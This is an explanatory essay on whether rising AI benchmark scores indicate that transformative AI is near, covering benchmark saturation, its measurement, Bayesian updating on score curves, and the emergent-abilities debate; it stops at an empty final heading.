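# Do rising AI benchmark scores signal that transformative AI is near?

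## The argument from rising scores to transformative AI

An artificial intelligence (AI) benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare AI models. The tasks can be exam questions, maths problems or software bugs, and the score is usually the share a model gets right. SWE-bench, a widely used programming test, consists of real issues from GitHub, a site where programmers keep and discuss their code. When SWE-bench appeared in late 2023, the best model solved about 2% of the issues. By spring 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview solved 93.9%, according to Jack Clark's *Automating AI Research* (2026).

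A score curve plots the best score on a benchmark against the models' release dates. The models along its upper edge are frontier models, the most capable at a given date. Many score curves climb from near zero to near the maximum within a year or two. The benchmark is then saturated, meaning that the best models score too close to the maximum for it to be useful in distinguishing them. CORE-Bench tests whether an AI system can reproduce a scientific paper's results from the paper's code. The best score on its hardest tasks was about 21.5% in September 2024. In December 2025 a model reached 95.5%, and one of CORE-Bench's creators declared the benchmark solved.

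Many people read rising benchmark scores as a sign that transformative AI is near, meaning AI that would change the economy and society about as much as the industrial revolution did. The best-known chart comes from METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that tests AI models. Instead of a percentage score, it plots the length of the tasks that models can complete, measured by how long the tasks take people, and that length has doubled every few months. The Indian Express reported that technology optimists cite the chart as proof that human-level AI is close, while people worried about AI safety cite it as a warning of catastrophe. The tasks all come from programming and AI research, a much narrower range of work than an industrial revolution would affect.

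### The milestones forecasters have in mind

The usual definition of transformative AI comes from Holden Karnofsky's *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2016), written for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy. He defined it roughly as AI that causes a transition comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution, or a larger one. He also listed more specific conditions, any one of which would probably suffice. AI systems could do everything that human scientists do, without human help, in developing a technology that drives such a transition. They could perform, at roughly the cost of human labor, the tasks that in 2016 made up most of the world's full-time jobs or earned more than half of its wages. Or a technology built around AI, such as surveillance or autonomous weapons, could drive the transition.

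Karnofsky chose the term to leave room for AI that lacks many human abilities. A system that sped up science enormously but failed at most jobs would qualify, so benchmark scores in a narrow field are more relevant than they first look. But the threshold is unclear. *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019), which compares several definitions, calls it far from obvious what a change on the scale of the industrial revolution would amount to. Luke Muehlhauser reported in *What Open Philanthropy Means by "Transformative AI"* that most people who came across the definition misunderstood it.

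Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is defined by what AI systems can do, whatever their effects. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a report from the research organization RAND, defines it as systems that can do most economically valuable work at or above human level across a wide range of domains. The report separates three stages that forecasters often treat as one. First, a capability exists, probably inside the company that built it. Firms then build it into products and workflows. Productivity, labor markets or national security measurably change only later. A computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on labor until 2045 can therefore both be right.

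Changing only the wording of a question can shift a forecast by decades. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, which Sarma and colleagues summarize, the median estimate was a 50% chance that machines would outperform humans at every task by 2047. The median date for the full automation of labor was 2116.

A nearer milestone is the automated AI researcher. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, uses the phrase for a system that can advance AI research under human supervision, and aims to have one by March 2028. Fortune (2026) described it as a system that could set its own research questions. In September 2026, OpenAI said it had already reached a lesser goal, a "research intern" that carries out well-defined tasks under human direction, including tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. *Research acceleration* (2026), a later OpenAI update, estimated that the company's AI agents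 completed on their own only 35% of research tasks that take a person four to eight hours. Clark considers a stricter milestone, a frontier model that trains its own successor with no human involved, and puts the chance of that by the end of 2028 at about 60%.

### Six premises

Between a steep score curve and the conclusion that transformative AI is near lie six premises:

1. The height and slope of the curve measure ability on a meaningful scale. A move from 20% to 80% has to correspond to some definite gain in ability, and a steeper curve has to mean faster progress.
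2. The benchmarks and results behind the curve are a fair sample. Tests are easiest to build where a program can check the answer, and developers choose which of their results to publish.
3. The gains did not come from leaked answers, targeted training, cheating or the test set-up. A model that met the questions during its training can score well without the ability.
4. Ability on tests carries over to real work, where goals are often unclear and nobody has packaged the problem in advance.
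5. AI with that level of ability would transform research or the economy, even though regulators, factories and laboratories may move at their own pace.
6. The trend lasts long enough to get there.

The argument needs all of this because it uses scores only as a proxy for broader ability. Nguyen (2026), in *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence*, gives the example of ImageNet, a test in which models classify photographs. Practical uses of computer vision go far beyond ImageNet's categories, but researchers valued a high score as evidence that a model could handle images in general. Nguyen argues that this inference holds only if the model did not train on the test data and has learned the concepts that the test is about. He cites image classifiers that recognized cows much more readily against grass than on a beach, evidently because they had partly learned to recognize pasture.

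How much each premise has to assume depends on the milestone. Programming tests resemble much of the daily work in an AI laboratory, so going from test scores to job performance is a smaller step for an automated AI researcher than for AI that could do most of the world's jobs. A false premise would not show that transformative AI is far off, since someone could still expect it soon on other grounds. In 2016, Karnofsky gave it at least a 10% chance within 20 years, although he found little trend data worth extrapolating. He relied mostly on long discussions with a few researchers about recent progress and the technical problems that remained.

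### How far a curve should move a forecast

An observation supports a hypothesis to the extent that it is more probable if the hypothesis is true than if it is false. The likelihood ratio puts a number on this:

likelihood ratio = P(observation, if transformative AI is near) ÷ P(observation, if it is not)

Forecasters update a probability (the prior) by converting it into odds, multiplying the odds by the likelihood ratio, and converting the result back into a probability (the posterior).

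In an example with invented numbers, a forecaster starts with a 20% probability of transformative AI within five years, which is odds of 0.2 ÷ 0.8 = 0.25. She thinks rapid saturation of benchmarks has a probability of 0.9 if transformative AI is that near and 0.6 if it is not. When she sees rapid saturation, she multiplies her odds by 0.9 ÷ 0.6 = 1.5, which gives 0.375. Her probability is now 0.375 ÷ 1.375, or about 27%, an increase of seven percentage points.

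The 0.6 does most of the work in this calculation. Benchmark designers may tend to pick tasks just beyond the reach of current models, and developers may then work on exactly those tasks. In that case rapid saturation would be common even in a world where transformative AI is decades away. Holding the other numbers fixed gives the following:

| Probability of rapid saturation if transformative AI is not near | Likelihood ratio | Posterior probability |
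|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 3.0 | 43% |
| 0.6 | 1.5 | 27% |
| 0.8 | 1.1 | 22% |
| 0.9 | 1.0 | 20% |

In the bottom row, the forecaster expects saturation whether or not transformative AI is near, so seeing it shouldn't change her estimate of timing. If any of the six premises fails, her expectations move closer to that row. For example, leaked test answers and tests that have little to do with anyone's job both make scores more likely to rise steeply when transformative AI is not near.

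With the same numbers, if scores had stalled, the ratio would have been 0.1 ÷ 0.4 = 0.25, and her forecast would have dropped from 20% to about 6%. Saturation can therefore be weak evidence that transformative AI is near, even though a long plateau would have been strong evidence against it.

If five benchmarks saturated, and each were independent evidence with a likelihood ratio of 1.5, the combined ratio would be about 7.6 and the forecast would rise to 65%. But the same few frontier models, which their developers train by similar methods, produce all five curves, so the first curve makes the others partly predictable. If whatever the curves have in common comes from a single cause that has no bearing on when transformative AI arrives, the right forecast could stay close to 27%.

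Forecasts also depend on the forecaster's priors and other knowledge. METR's researchers work on the same chart, yet when a reporter asked them how likely it was that an intelligence explosion (a runaway loop in which AI systems build ever better AI systems) would start in 2026, their answers ranged from less than 1% to around 10%, according to The Indian Express.

### The case for reading the curves

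Forecasters have few other measures that are as frequent, public and easy to compare as benchmark scores. Large surveys of experts come out a year or more apart. Economic effects can take far longer to appear. Sarma and colleagues cite research on American manufacturing in which the productivity gains from electricity came two to four decades after its adoption. Benchmark scores, by contrast, are available when a model is released. Between November 17 and December 11, 2025, four companies released major new models, and each briefly took top positions on benchmarks before the next one overtook it. Forecasters can also compare a model from 2023 directly with one from 2026 by testing both on the same tasks, which they cannot do with revenue figures or expert opinion.

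Clark, who co-founded Anthropic, makes the fullest positive case from data of this kind. He grants that every benchmark is flawed and bases his argument on scores rising together across tests of many separate skills. On MLE-bench, a set of 75 machine-learning competitions, the best score rose from 16.9% in October 2024 to 64.4% in February 2026. Another test, which Anthropic runs on its own models, has no maximum score. The model must make the training code of a small language model run as fast as possible. The average speedup rose from 2.9 times in May 2025 to 52 times in April 2026. A human researcher would need an estimated four to eight hours to reach a speedup of 4 times. AI systems still trailed humans on some tests. On PostTrainBench, where AI systems fine-tune small models, the best of them scored 25% to 28% in April 2026, compared with 51% for the versions that human researchers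 had tuned.

Clark then connects these skills to AI research, most of which, he says, consists of cleaning data, launching experiments and fixing whatever breaks when a system grows. AI that could do this engineering might advance the field without radical new ideas, though more slowly than AI that had them. He sees only a 30% chance of fully automated AI research by the end of 2027 because he thinks it also requires some creativity, which, as of May 2026, he had not yet seen AI systems show in a major way.

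Pooling many benchmarks reduces the effect of flaws that differ between tests, such as ambiguous questions in one and a leaked answer file in another, but not of a flaw they all share. Clark himself points out that AI is unusually well suited to kernel design, the writing of low-level code that runs AI computations on chips, because a machine can check the result. Results on most of the benchmarks he lists can also be checked by machine. His employer also makes several of the models whose scores he cites.

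### The case against

The opposing case accepts the scores but disputes how surprising they are. Sarma and colleagues describe public benchmarks as the main tool for tracking AI progress but judge that they are failing as reliable measures. Their report synthesizes other people's research; language models drafted most of its prose, and the researchers checked and revised it. They cite Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good one once people make it their target. Developers compete on benchmarks, so they have reason to train toward them, and scores can then rise more than the ability they are meant to measure. A model that scores 95% on a reasoning test may have learned to handle that test's format.

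Sarma and colleagues' hardest example is ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract puzzles designed to resist memorization. By February 2026, the top score they list had reached roughly 85%. They could not tell whether the models had improved at abstract reasoning or only at puzzles of that type.

They also consider the objection that AI ability is uneven. A model may write code like an expert and fail at basic physical reasoning. If this persists, a system that beats people in 80% of domains could be very close to AGI or very far from it, depending on what the other 20% contains, and its average score across tests would look the same either way.

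Doubt about what a score measures is not evidence that the AI lacks the ability, however, and Sarma and colleagues do not advise ignoring the scores. They recommend tests with secret questions or questions that change every month, and they include private benchmarks and METR's measure of task length among the indicators worth following. They put more trust in the growth of computing power and investment. Nobody can inflate those figures by training a model on the answers, but they measure what goes into AI systems, and Sarma and colleagues concede that computing power is necessary but not sufficient for capability.

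## What a saturated benchmark shows

A benchmark is saturated when the best models score near its ceiling and their scores are too close to tell them apart. Researchers who count saturated benchmarks often test for only one of these conditions, and other people treat a benchmark as finished once a model beats the average human score. The same benchmark can meet one of these criteria and fail another, so the number of saturated benchmarks depends heavily on which one a researcher picks.

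### Competing criteria

The human baseline is the simplest criterion for saturation, but a test can remain useful long after models exceed that baseline. If skilled people average 70% on a test and the five best models score between 75% and 95%, the test still ranks the models clearly. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) reject the criterion for this reason in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*. They add that many benchmarks have no human baseline, or have one that researchers measured inconsistently.

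In *The Price of Intelligence*, a study of AI prices, Zhu (2026) judges whether each of 64 benchmarks is saturated by how close models' scores are to 100%. For each month, Zhu takes the most capable tenth of the models released so far and counts a benchmark as saturated once half of them reach a chosen score. By August 2026, one benchmark was saturated with a required score of 98%, three with 95%, and six with 90%.

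The three benchmarks that pass at the middle tolerance are HellaSwag, MATH Level 5 and a mock version of an American school mathematics contest. In HellaSwag, models pick the most plausible ending to a short passage. MATH Level 5 contains the hardest problems in a popular set of competition questions, and it is the only one of the three that also passes at a tolerance of 0.02.

Akhtar and colleagues ask instead whether a benchmark can still separate the best models. They found high or very high saturation in 29 of 60 benchmarks (48%), compared with Zhu's 5% at the middle tolerance. The results differ partly because the two studies cover different sets of benchmarks, but they also judge the same benchmark differently. In Akhtar and colleagues' data, the five best models on LiveBench were within 1.1 points of each other, so it counts as very highly saturated. But those models scored only about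 79%, and LiveBench never counts as saturated in Zhu's data.

Akhtar and colleagues use a separate term, stagnation, for a benchmark whose top models have indistinguishable scores that are still well below the ceiling. A new kind of model could pull ahead on such a benchmark and make it useful again. Their index doesn't separate stagnation from saturation, because they rarely knew a benchmark's true ceiling and used the best score so far instead, which places the top model at the ceiling every time. The 48% is therefore the share of benchmarks on which the leading models score about the same, whether at 99% or at 79%.

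### How the saturation index works

The index compares the gap between the best and fifth-best scores with the gap that chance could produce. For a score *s* on a test with *n* questions, Akhtar and colleagues estimate the standard error, the typical size of a chance error, as

standard error = √( *s*(1 − *s*) ÷ √*n* )

The textbook formula divides by *n*. They divide by √*n* because some benchmarks have hundreds of thousands of questions, and the textbook formula would make tiny differences on those tests look meaningful. They then combine the standard errors of the two scores, by taking the square root of the sum of their squares, and calculate

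*R* = (best score − fifth-best score) ÷ combined standard error

saturation index = exp(−*R*²)

The index is 1 when the top five models tie, and it falls toward 0 as their scores spread out. A value of 0.7 or more counts as high saturation.

MATH-500, for example, has 500 competition problems. The best model in the data scored 99.2% and the fifth-best 98.2%, a difference of five problems. The combined standard error is 3.4 points, so *R* is about 0.3 and the index is 0.92. With the textbook formula, the combined standard error is only 0.7 points and the index drops to 0.14, which would count as low saturation. The last column below gives the same recalculation for three other benchmarks.

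| Benchmark | Questions | Gap between best and fifth-best score | Published index | Index with textbook formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 500 | 1.0 point | 0.92 | 0.14 |
| LiveBench | 1,000 | 1.1 points | 0.99 | 0.70 |
| LiveCodeBench | 1,000 | 3.9 points | 0.77 | below 0.01 |
| TruthfulQA | 817 | 6.7 points | 0.55 | below 0.01 |

Akhtar and colleagues tested this sensitivity. Switching to the textbook formula left the order of the 60 benchmarks much the same, with a rank correlation of 0.92. But only 18% of the benchmarks stayed in the same saturation category, out of five, although most of the others moved by just one. So their ranking of benchmarks by saturation is more reliable than their claim that nearly half are saturated.

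### What delays saturation

To choose the 60 benchmarks, Akhtar and colleagues started with the 190 mentioned in 61 reports that major AI developers published between January 2022 and November 2025. They kept text-only tests that appeared in at least five reports and had public documentation, clear scoring rules and up-to-date results. They then added some widely cited tests and some that filled gaps, such as multilingual ones. Twenty-three researchers recorded the benchmarks' properties, and a second person reviewed every entry. Akhtar and colleagues acknowledge that the sample leans toward tests that developers like to report.

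Age and size were the most consistent predictors of saturation. Of the benchmarks less than two years old, 43% were saturated, compared with 55% of those more than five years old. That difference is not statistically significant on its own, and the 43% figure suggests that many benchmarks lose their usefulness soon after release. Benchmarks with more questions were less saturated. Some of that is built into the index, because more questions mean a smaller standard error and therefore a lower index value for the same gap in scores.

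Several features that designers rely on made no clear difference:

- **Secret questions.** Public and private benchmarks were about equally saturated. Only four of the 60 were private, though, which is too few to rule out a benefit.
- **Open-ended answers.** Tests that require a written answer were about as saturated as multiple-choice tests.
- **Varied wording.** Tests that generate questions from templates did not differ significantly from the rest.
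- **Several languages.** Multilingual tests were less saturated, but they were also 16 months younger on average, which largely accounts for it.

Tests written by experts held out longer than others of similar age. Akhtar and colleagues name BIG-Bench Hard and ARC-AGI as examples, though the ARC Prize Foundation (2026), in *Claude Opus 5*, has since reported a score of 97.5% on the first version of ARC-AGI. Akhtar and colleagues also recommend larger test sets and regularly adding new questions. Their data show which properties correlate with saturation but cannot establish that any of them causes it.

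### FrontierMath Tier 4

FrontierMath is a mathematics benchmark from Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress, and Tier 4 is its hardest level. Professional mathematicians wrote the original 50 Tier 4 problems to match the difficulty of research questions. Each has a definite answer that a program can check.

When Tier 4 came out in July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of its problems. By May 2026 the best score was 48%. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% and then solved the last problem no AI system had solved. Epoch AI declared the tier saturated, according to *The Last High Wall of AI Mathematics Has Fallen!* (2026) by the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI.

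Epoch AI changed the problems between May and September, publishing a corrected version with 43 Tier 4 problems in June 2026. The update addressed errors in 42% of FrontierMath problems across all tiers, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026). A model that solves a problem correctly gets no credit if the stored answer is wrong, so the old scores may have understated what models could do.

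A score of 48% on 50 problems is 24 correct answers. If the model had failed all seven of the problems that were later removed, the same 24 answers would give it 56% on the remaining 43, with no improvement in the model. Corrected answers to the other problems could raise its score further. Some of the rise from 48% to 97.6% may therefore come from the corrections to the benchmark, and running the May model on the corrected set would show how much. The earlier rise, from 5% to 48%, came before the corrections, so they did not contribute to it.

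The small number of problems also makes the scores imprecise. A score of 48% on 50 problems has a standard error of about seven points by the textbook formula. On the corrected set, each problem is worth 2.3 points, and a score of 97.6% means the model missed one problem.

Whether Tier 4 is saturated again depends on the criterion. Zhu's data include 72 models' scores on it and end in August 2026, when fewer than half of the most capable tenth of models had passed 95%, so it was not yet saturated by that standard. One model at 97.6% would not change that. Tier 4 can no longer measure how much the leading model improves, but it can still rank the other models if they are well behind GPT-6 Astra.

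### When the true ceiling is below 100%

Many benchmarks besides FrontierMath have had errors. Akhtar and colleagues found published reports of quality problems for 40 of the 60 benchmarks they studied. The problems include wrong answers and ambiguous questions, but also leaked questions and unbalanced samples. In SWE-bench Verified, a selection of SWE-bench tasks, OpenAI found tests that reject working code.

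If 6% of the answers in a test's answer key are wrong, a model that solves every problem correctly will score only 94%. Under Zhu's rule with a tolerance of 0.05, the test would not count as saturated even if a model solved every problem correctly. A model that scored 97% would have to give some of the key's wrong answers, which would suggest that it had seen them before.

A plateau at 90% can mean that the remaining questions are too hard for the models or that many of them are flawed. The score is the same in both cases, so someone has to check the failed questions before concluding that AI has reached a limit or that the test is solved.

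### What follows from a score at the ceiling

A score near the ceiling sets a lower bound on ability. It shows that the model can solve most problems of that kind and difficulty under the test's conditions, provided it didn't cheat or have leaked answers. More questions make the bound tighter. If the 43 corrected Tier 4 problems were a random sample from a large pool of similar ones, a model that missed one of them could have a success rate as low as 89% on the whole pool, at 95% confidence. Even a perfect score would be compatible with a success rate of 93% on the pool.

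A perfect score sets no upper bound on a model's ability. A model that can just manage the hardest problem on a test and a model that finds every problem easy can both score 100%. Once a benchmark is saturated, the next model will score close to the maximum whether it is slightly or vastly better than the last one, so its score gives forecasters almost no evidence about how fast AI is now improving (the likelihood ratio is about 1).

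Saturation also does not show that models have mastered the skill a benchmark is named after. Each Tier 4 problem has a precise statement and a single answer. Research mathematicians also decide which questions are worth asking and write proofs that other people can check. Only mathematical results outside tests can show whether AI can do this.

The unevenness that Sarma and colleagues describe across domains can also occur within a single test. A model could score 97% on a 1,000-question test and still fail all 30 questions of one type. However, Akhtar and colleagues do not regard saturation as bad in itself. If a test is valid and covers a clearly defined task, scores near its ceiling can mean that models have mastered the task. That conclusion is safer for solving competition problems with short answers than for mathematics in general.

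### Estimating ability from solved tasks

Researchers usually respond to saturation by writing a harder test, which takes time and money. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026), by researchers at LASR Labs, the UK's AI Security Institute and other institutions, examines whether the old tests can provide information beyond their scores. A score records only whether a model solved a task, while a transcript also includes the steps the model took, such as its reasoning and tool use.

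The researchers simulated saturation with past models. They grouped models by the half-year in which they were released and used each group to predict the abilities of the next. A task counted as saturated if the three most capable models in the earlier group had all solved it, and the remaining tasks formed a harder set. The prediction methods used only transcripts of correct solutions to saturated tasks, so they could not infer a new model's ability from its mistakes. The researchers then compared the predictions with the new model's performance on the harder set, measured with an item response model, which estimates ability from the tasks a system solves and their difficulty.

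The main experiment covered 16 new models from late 2025 and early 2026, in science, mathematics, programming and cybersecurity. The baseline was to assume that every new model had the average ability of the earlier group.

| Prediction method | Mean squared error |
|---|---|
| Baseline | 1.37 |
| A language model grades each transcript separately | 1.01 |
| Numerical representation of each transcript's text | 1.01 |
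| Simple features, such as length and writing style | 0.86 |
| A language model compares transcripts in pairs | 0.26 |

Comparing transcripts in pairs reduced the error by a factor of 5.3, and no other method was significantly better than the baseline across the four fields combined. The typical error fell from about 1.2 to 0.5 units on the ability scale. Within individual fields, the improvement was statistically significant only in programming and cybersecurity.

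The baseline is easy to beat because it assumes that AI made no progress from one half-year to the next. Extending the recent trend would probably have predicted the new models better, but the main experiment did not include that comparison. The experiment shows that transcripts contain information that saturated scores lack, but not that forecasts based on transcripts improve on an ordinary trend forecast.

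Much of the information was in the models' reasoning. When the researchers removed the reasoning from the transcripts, the error more than tripled in science, programming and cybersecurity. This is a practical problem because developers of closed models usually keep the full reasoning private. Even so, in a programming test on six closed models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, paired comparison without the reasoning beat the baseline every time.

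The method was less reliable over a longer period. The researchers repeated the experiment in science and mathematics for every half-year from early 2024 to early 2026. In four of the ten cases, paired comparison did no better than the baseline.

The method's worst failure was in mathematics in early 2025, when it first had to predict reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. Using data only from the non-reasoning models of late 2024, it underestimated the five reasoning models by 2.1 to 3.0 units. Their mean squared error was 6.20, compared with 0.24 for the three other models from the same period. Removing the reasoning still left an error of 3.37, so the extra text explained only part of the failure.

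Paired comparison failed when a new type of model solved problems in a different way, which is also when forecasters would most need to know how far ability had jumped. Greater ability alone did not cause such failures. In the main experiment, the method's error did not grow as new models moved further ahead of the earlier ones.

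## Why the shape of a score curve is not the rate of progress

A saturated benchmark cannot show how fast AI is improving. Before saturation the score does move, but the slope of its curve still doesn't measure the speed of progress, because a percentage point is not a fixed unit like a kilometre. How many more tasks a model can solve after a given improvement depends on which tasks the benchmark's designers included.

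### Steady progress on a percentage scale

Suppose that AI ability rises by exactly the same amount every year. One way to measure ability is in log-odds, the natural logarithm of the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. A model that solves half the tasks on a test has odds of 1 and log-odds of 0. A model that solves 73% has odds of 0.73 ÷ 0.27, or about 2.7, and log-odds of 1. Each further unit multiplies the odds by 2.7 again. If all the tasks are equally difficult, and ability is measured relative to that difficulty, then

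score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−ability))

With a gain of one unit a year, the scores are as follows.

| Year | Ability | Score | Gain since the previous year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −3 | 5% | |
| 1 | −2 | 12% | 7 points |
| 2 | −1 | 27% | 15 points |
| 3 | 0 | 50% | 23 points |
| 4 | 1 | 73% | 23 points |
| 5 | 2 | 88% | 15 points |
| 6 | 3 | 95% | 7 points |

The curve seems to accelerate until year 3 and stall after year 4, although ability grows at the same rate throughout. An analyst who compared the first two years (11 points a year on average) with the next two (23 points a year) would conclude that the rate of progress had doubled.

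The same gain in points also represents different gains in ability at different scores. Going from 50% to 60% takes 0.4 units of ability, while going from 85% to 95% takes 1.2.

Log-odds are a conventional unit, and equal steps in log-odds may not correspond to equal steps in underlying ability. The example still shows that steady progress can produce an S-shaped curve, so the S-shape alone isn't evidence that progress sped up or slowed down.

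### Tasks of similar difficulty

How sharply a score rises also depends on how the designers spread the difficulty of the tasks. Suppose two tests use tasks that are nearly all-or-nothing, so that a model solves 98% of tasks one unit below its ability and 2% of tasks one unit above it. The first test spreads its tasks evenly over seven levels of difficulty, from −3 to 3, while every task in the second has a difficulty of 0. Ability again rises by one unit a year.

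| Year | Ability | Score, tasks spread out | Score, tasks clustered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −3 | 7% | 0% |
| 1 | −2 | 21% | 0% |
| 2 | −1 | 36% | 2% |
| 3 | 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 4 | 1 | 64% | 98% |
| 5 | 2 | 79% | 100% |
| 6 | 3 | 93% | 100% |

The same models' scores rise in an almost straight line on the first test. On the second, their scores stay near zero for two years and then rise from 2% to 98% over the next two. Designers who look for tasks just beyond the reach of current models may unintentionally create this kind of clustering in difficulty.

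Tasks can also cluster because they all require the same skill. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (Zhao, Qin and colleagues, 2025) gives an example using MMLU, a multiple-choice exam that covers many academic subjects. The researchers randomly reset part of a small language model 80 times and retrained each copy on a mixture of news text and exam questions. When exam questions made up 5% of the mixture, most copies scored close to zero because they did not produce a valid multiple-choice answer. When they made up more than 20%, all 80 copies scored around 25%, the score expected from random guessing, or higher. Learning the answer format therefore added about 25 points, even for a model that knew none of the answers.

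### Tasks with many steps

Long tasks exaggerate small differences in reliability. If a task has *n* steps, a model completes each one correctly with probability *p*, and any error ruins the result, then the chance of success is *pⁿ*. This assumes that errors are independent and that the model never goes back to fix one.

| Reliability per step | 1 step | 5 steps | 20 steps | 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
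| 0.90 | 90% | 59% | 12% | below 0.1% |
| 0.95 | 95% | 77% | 36% | 0.6% |
| 0.99 | 99% | 95% | 82% | 37% |

The same three models would score near the maximum from the start on a benchmark of single steps, rise from 12% to 82% on a benchmark of 20-step tasks, and score near zero on a benchmark of 100-step tasks until the last improvement. A forecaster who saw only the 100-step results might think that a new ability had appeared, when the error rate per step had fallen from 5% to 1%.

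Real models correct some of their mistakes, which raises their success on long tasks above what the formula predicts. An early mistake can also make later ones more likely.

### The debate over emergent abilities

Researchers debated this effect in 2022 and 2023, using much weaker models than today's. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) called an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones do not. They concluded that extrapolating from smaller models could not predict such abilities. They plotted scores against model size rather than release date, but changing the scoring rule can change the shape of either kind of curve.

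Three-digit addition was a well-known case of a score rising sharply with model size. Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci (2025) report in their survey, *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, that a model with 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) got 1% of the sums right, one with 13 billion got 8%, and one with 175 billion got 80%. If a correct answer required four digits and errors were independent, those scores would correspond to success rates of 32%, 53% and 95% per digit. That is still a large improvement, but it starts well above zero.

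In 2023, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo made this into a general explanation in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* They had models from OpenAI's GPT-3 family multiply two-digit numbers and add four-digit numbers. When they gave credit only for completely correct answers, performance on the longer answers jumped at the largest model. They then scored the same answers by token edit distance, the number of tokens (pieces of text, here roughly digits) they would have to add, delete or replace to correct an answer. By that measure, performance improved smoothly with model size.

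When researchers generated more test questions, they found that small models which had appeared to fail completely did better than chance. Small tests easily miss this, because a model that solves one problem in a thousand will usually score zero on a test with 100 questions.

Schaeffer and colleagues next examined BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks for language models. More than 92% of the emergent abilities that Wei had listed there appeared under two scoring rules, neither of which gives partial credit. For LaMDA, a family of Google models, the jumps disappeared when they used the Brier score, which measures how far a model's stated probabilities are from the correct answer. They also created jumps on purpose with a simple image-reconstruction network. Its error fell smoothly as the network grew, but the share of images with an error below a chosen cutoff rose abruptly.

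Schaeffer and colleagues said they were not claiming that language models cannot have emergent abilities, and later work has challenged how far their explanation goes. Berti and colleagues object that token edit distance is a poor measure of arithmetic. For example, if a model adds 4237 and 5487 and answers 2724 instead of 9724, it is off by 7,000, but only one digit needs replacing. They also point to tasks where scores jumped even under rules that give partial credit, such as French-to-English translation. The translation example is weaker than it looks because BLEU, the measure it relies on, can also change abruptly. BLEU measures overlap with a reference translation, and in simulations by Schaeffer and colleagues it dropped sharply after a slight rise in the error rate.

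Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) provide better evidence in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*. They trained models of three sizes, tested them repeatedly during training, and compared the results with each model's pre-training loss, which measures how badly it predicts text. On MMLU and C-Eval, a similar exam in Chinese, all three models performed at the level of guessing until their loss fell to about 2.2, and then began to improve. The turning point remained when the researchers measured the probability each model gave to the correct answer, which can change by any small amount. The Brier score was less clear-cut because it began to improve before the turning point, although the researchers argue that such an improvement need not mean a model is better at the task.

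Zhao and colleagues offer an explanation that partly supports both sides. They trained hundreds of small models to add long numbers, varying the random starting point, and tested them on longer numbers than they had seen in training. At many model sizes, the results clustered into successes and failures. As size increased, the most common result jumped from failure to success, while the share of successful runs mostly rose gradually. The two clusters remained when Zhao and colleagues replaced accuracy with a continuous measure of error. So each model either had the skill or lacked it, but there was no single size at which the skill appeared. Developers rarely train the same large model many times, and a curve with only one model at each size can look sudden or smooth by chance.

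Sharp jumps may also be rarer than the early examples suggested. Berti and colleagues describe an analysis by Sun and Wang that covered more than 1,000 openly available models on six benchmarks and more than 4,500 on six harder ones. None of the 12 benchmarks showed a sharp transition. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the inner workings of AI models, concludes that the choice of metric explains some reported jumps but not all. A jump in accuracy is therefore weak evidence of a jump in ability until someone has scored the same answers in another way, but forecasters cannot assume that every ability grows smoothly.

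### What scores without a natural unit can show

The objection to reading speed from a score curve can be stated without any particular formula:

1. Claims about speed compare the sizes of gains. "Progress was twice as fast this year" has a definite meaning only if both years' gains are in the same unit.
2. On most benchmarks, the unit comes from the choice and weighting of tasks, for which designers have no agreed principle. Adding 50 easy tasks to a test makes early progress look larger.
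3. A higher score is therefore evidence of greater ability, but it does not reveal how much greater. The relationship between the two could be almost any rising curve.
4. Such a curve can stretch one part of the scale and compress another, which is enough to make steady progress look like acceleration or hide an acceleration that really happened.

The second step is the most open to dispute. If a benchmark were a random sample of the tasks in some job, a score of 60% would mean that the model can do about 60% of such tasks. Another possible natural unit is the time a task takes a human, which METR uses. Item response models put scores from many tests on a common scale, but the size of a unit on that scale depends on the curve that researchers assume between ability and success.

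The third step is also stronger than it needs to be. Researchers who look at the tasks often have some idea where a test bunches them together, so some distortions are more plausible than others. But even a perfect scale of performance on mathematics questions would not measure mathematical ability as a whole.

If the argument is right, it rules out some common readings of a curve and leaves others alone.

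| Reading | Needs equal units of ability? |
|---|---|
| Model B did better than model A on this test | No |
| A model can now solve problems of this kind | No |
| Company B reached this score eight months after company A | No, because the unit is months |
| A score of 50% means AI is halfway to AGI | Yes, and also a known start and end point |
| The curve bends upward here, so progress sped up | Yes |
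| On the current trend, AI will be twice as capable by a given date | Yes |

The date of a score curve's inflection point, where the curve is steepest, depends as much on how hard the designers made the test as on anything the AI developers did. In the first example, the curve is steepest at year 3 because the models' ability then equals the difficulty of the tasks. If the tasks were two units harder, the same models' curve would be steepest at year 5.

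Extending a score curve can be a reasonable way to predict future scores on the same test, at least until they approach the ceiling, and later results will show whether the prediction was right. But we cannot treat the line as a forecast of ability. Even a long straight line does not justify this, because any steadily rising curve can be made straight by choosing the right scale.

Benchmark scores are more reliable for ranking models than for measuring how fast they are improving, but rankings can fail too. Suppose one model solves 60% of a test's easier problems and 5% of its hardest, while another solves 40% and 20%. Which model scores higher overall depends on how many problems of each kind the test includes. Milestones avoid this problem if they name a particular achievement, such as the first solution to a specific problem.

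### Thresholds that matter in practice

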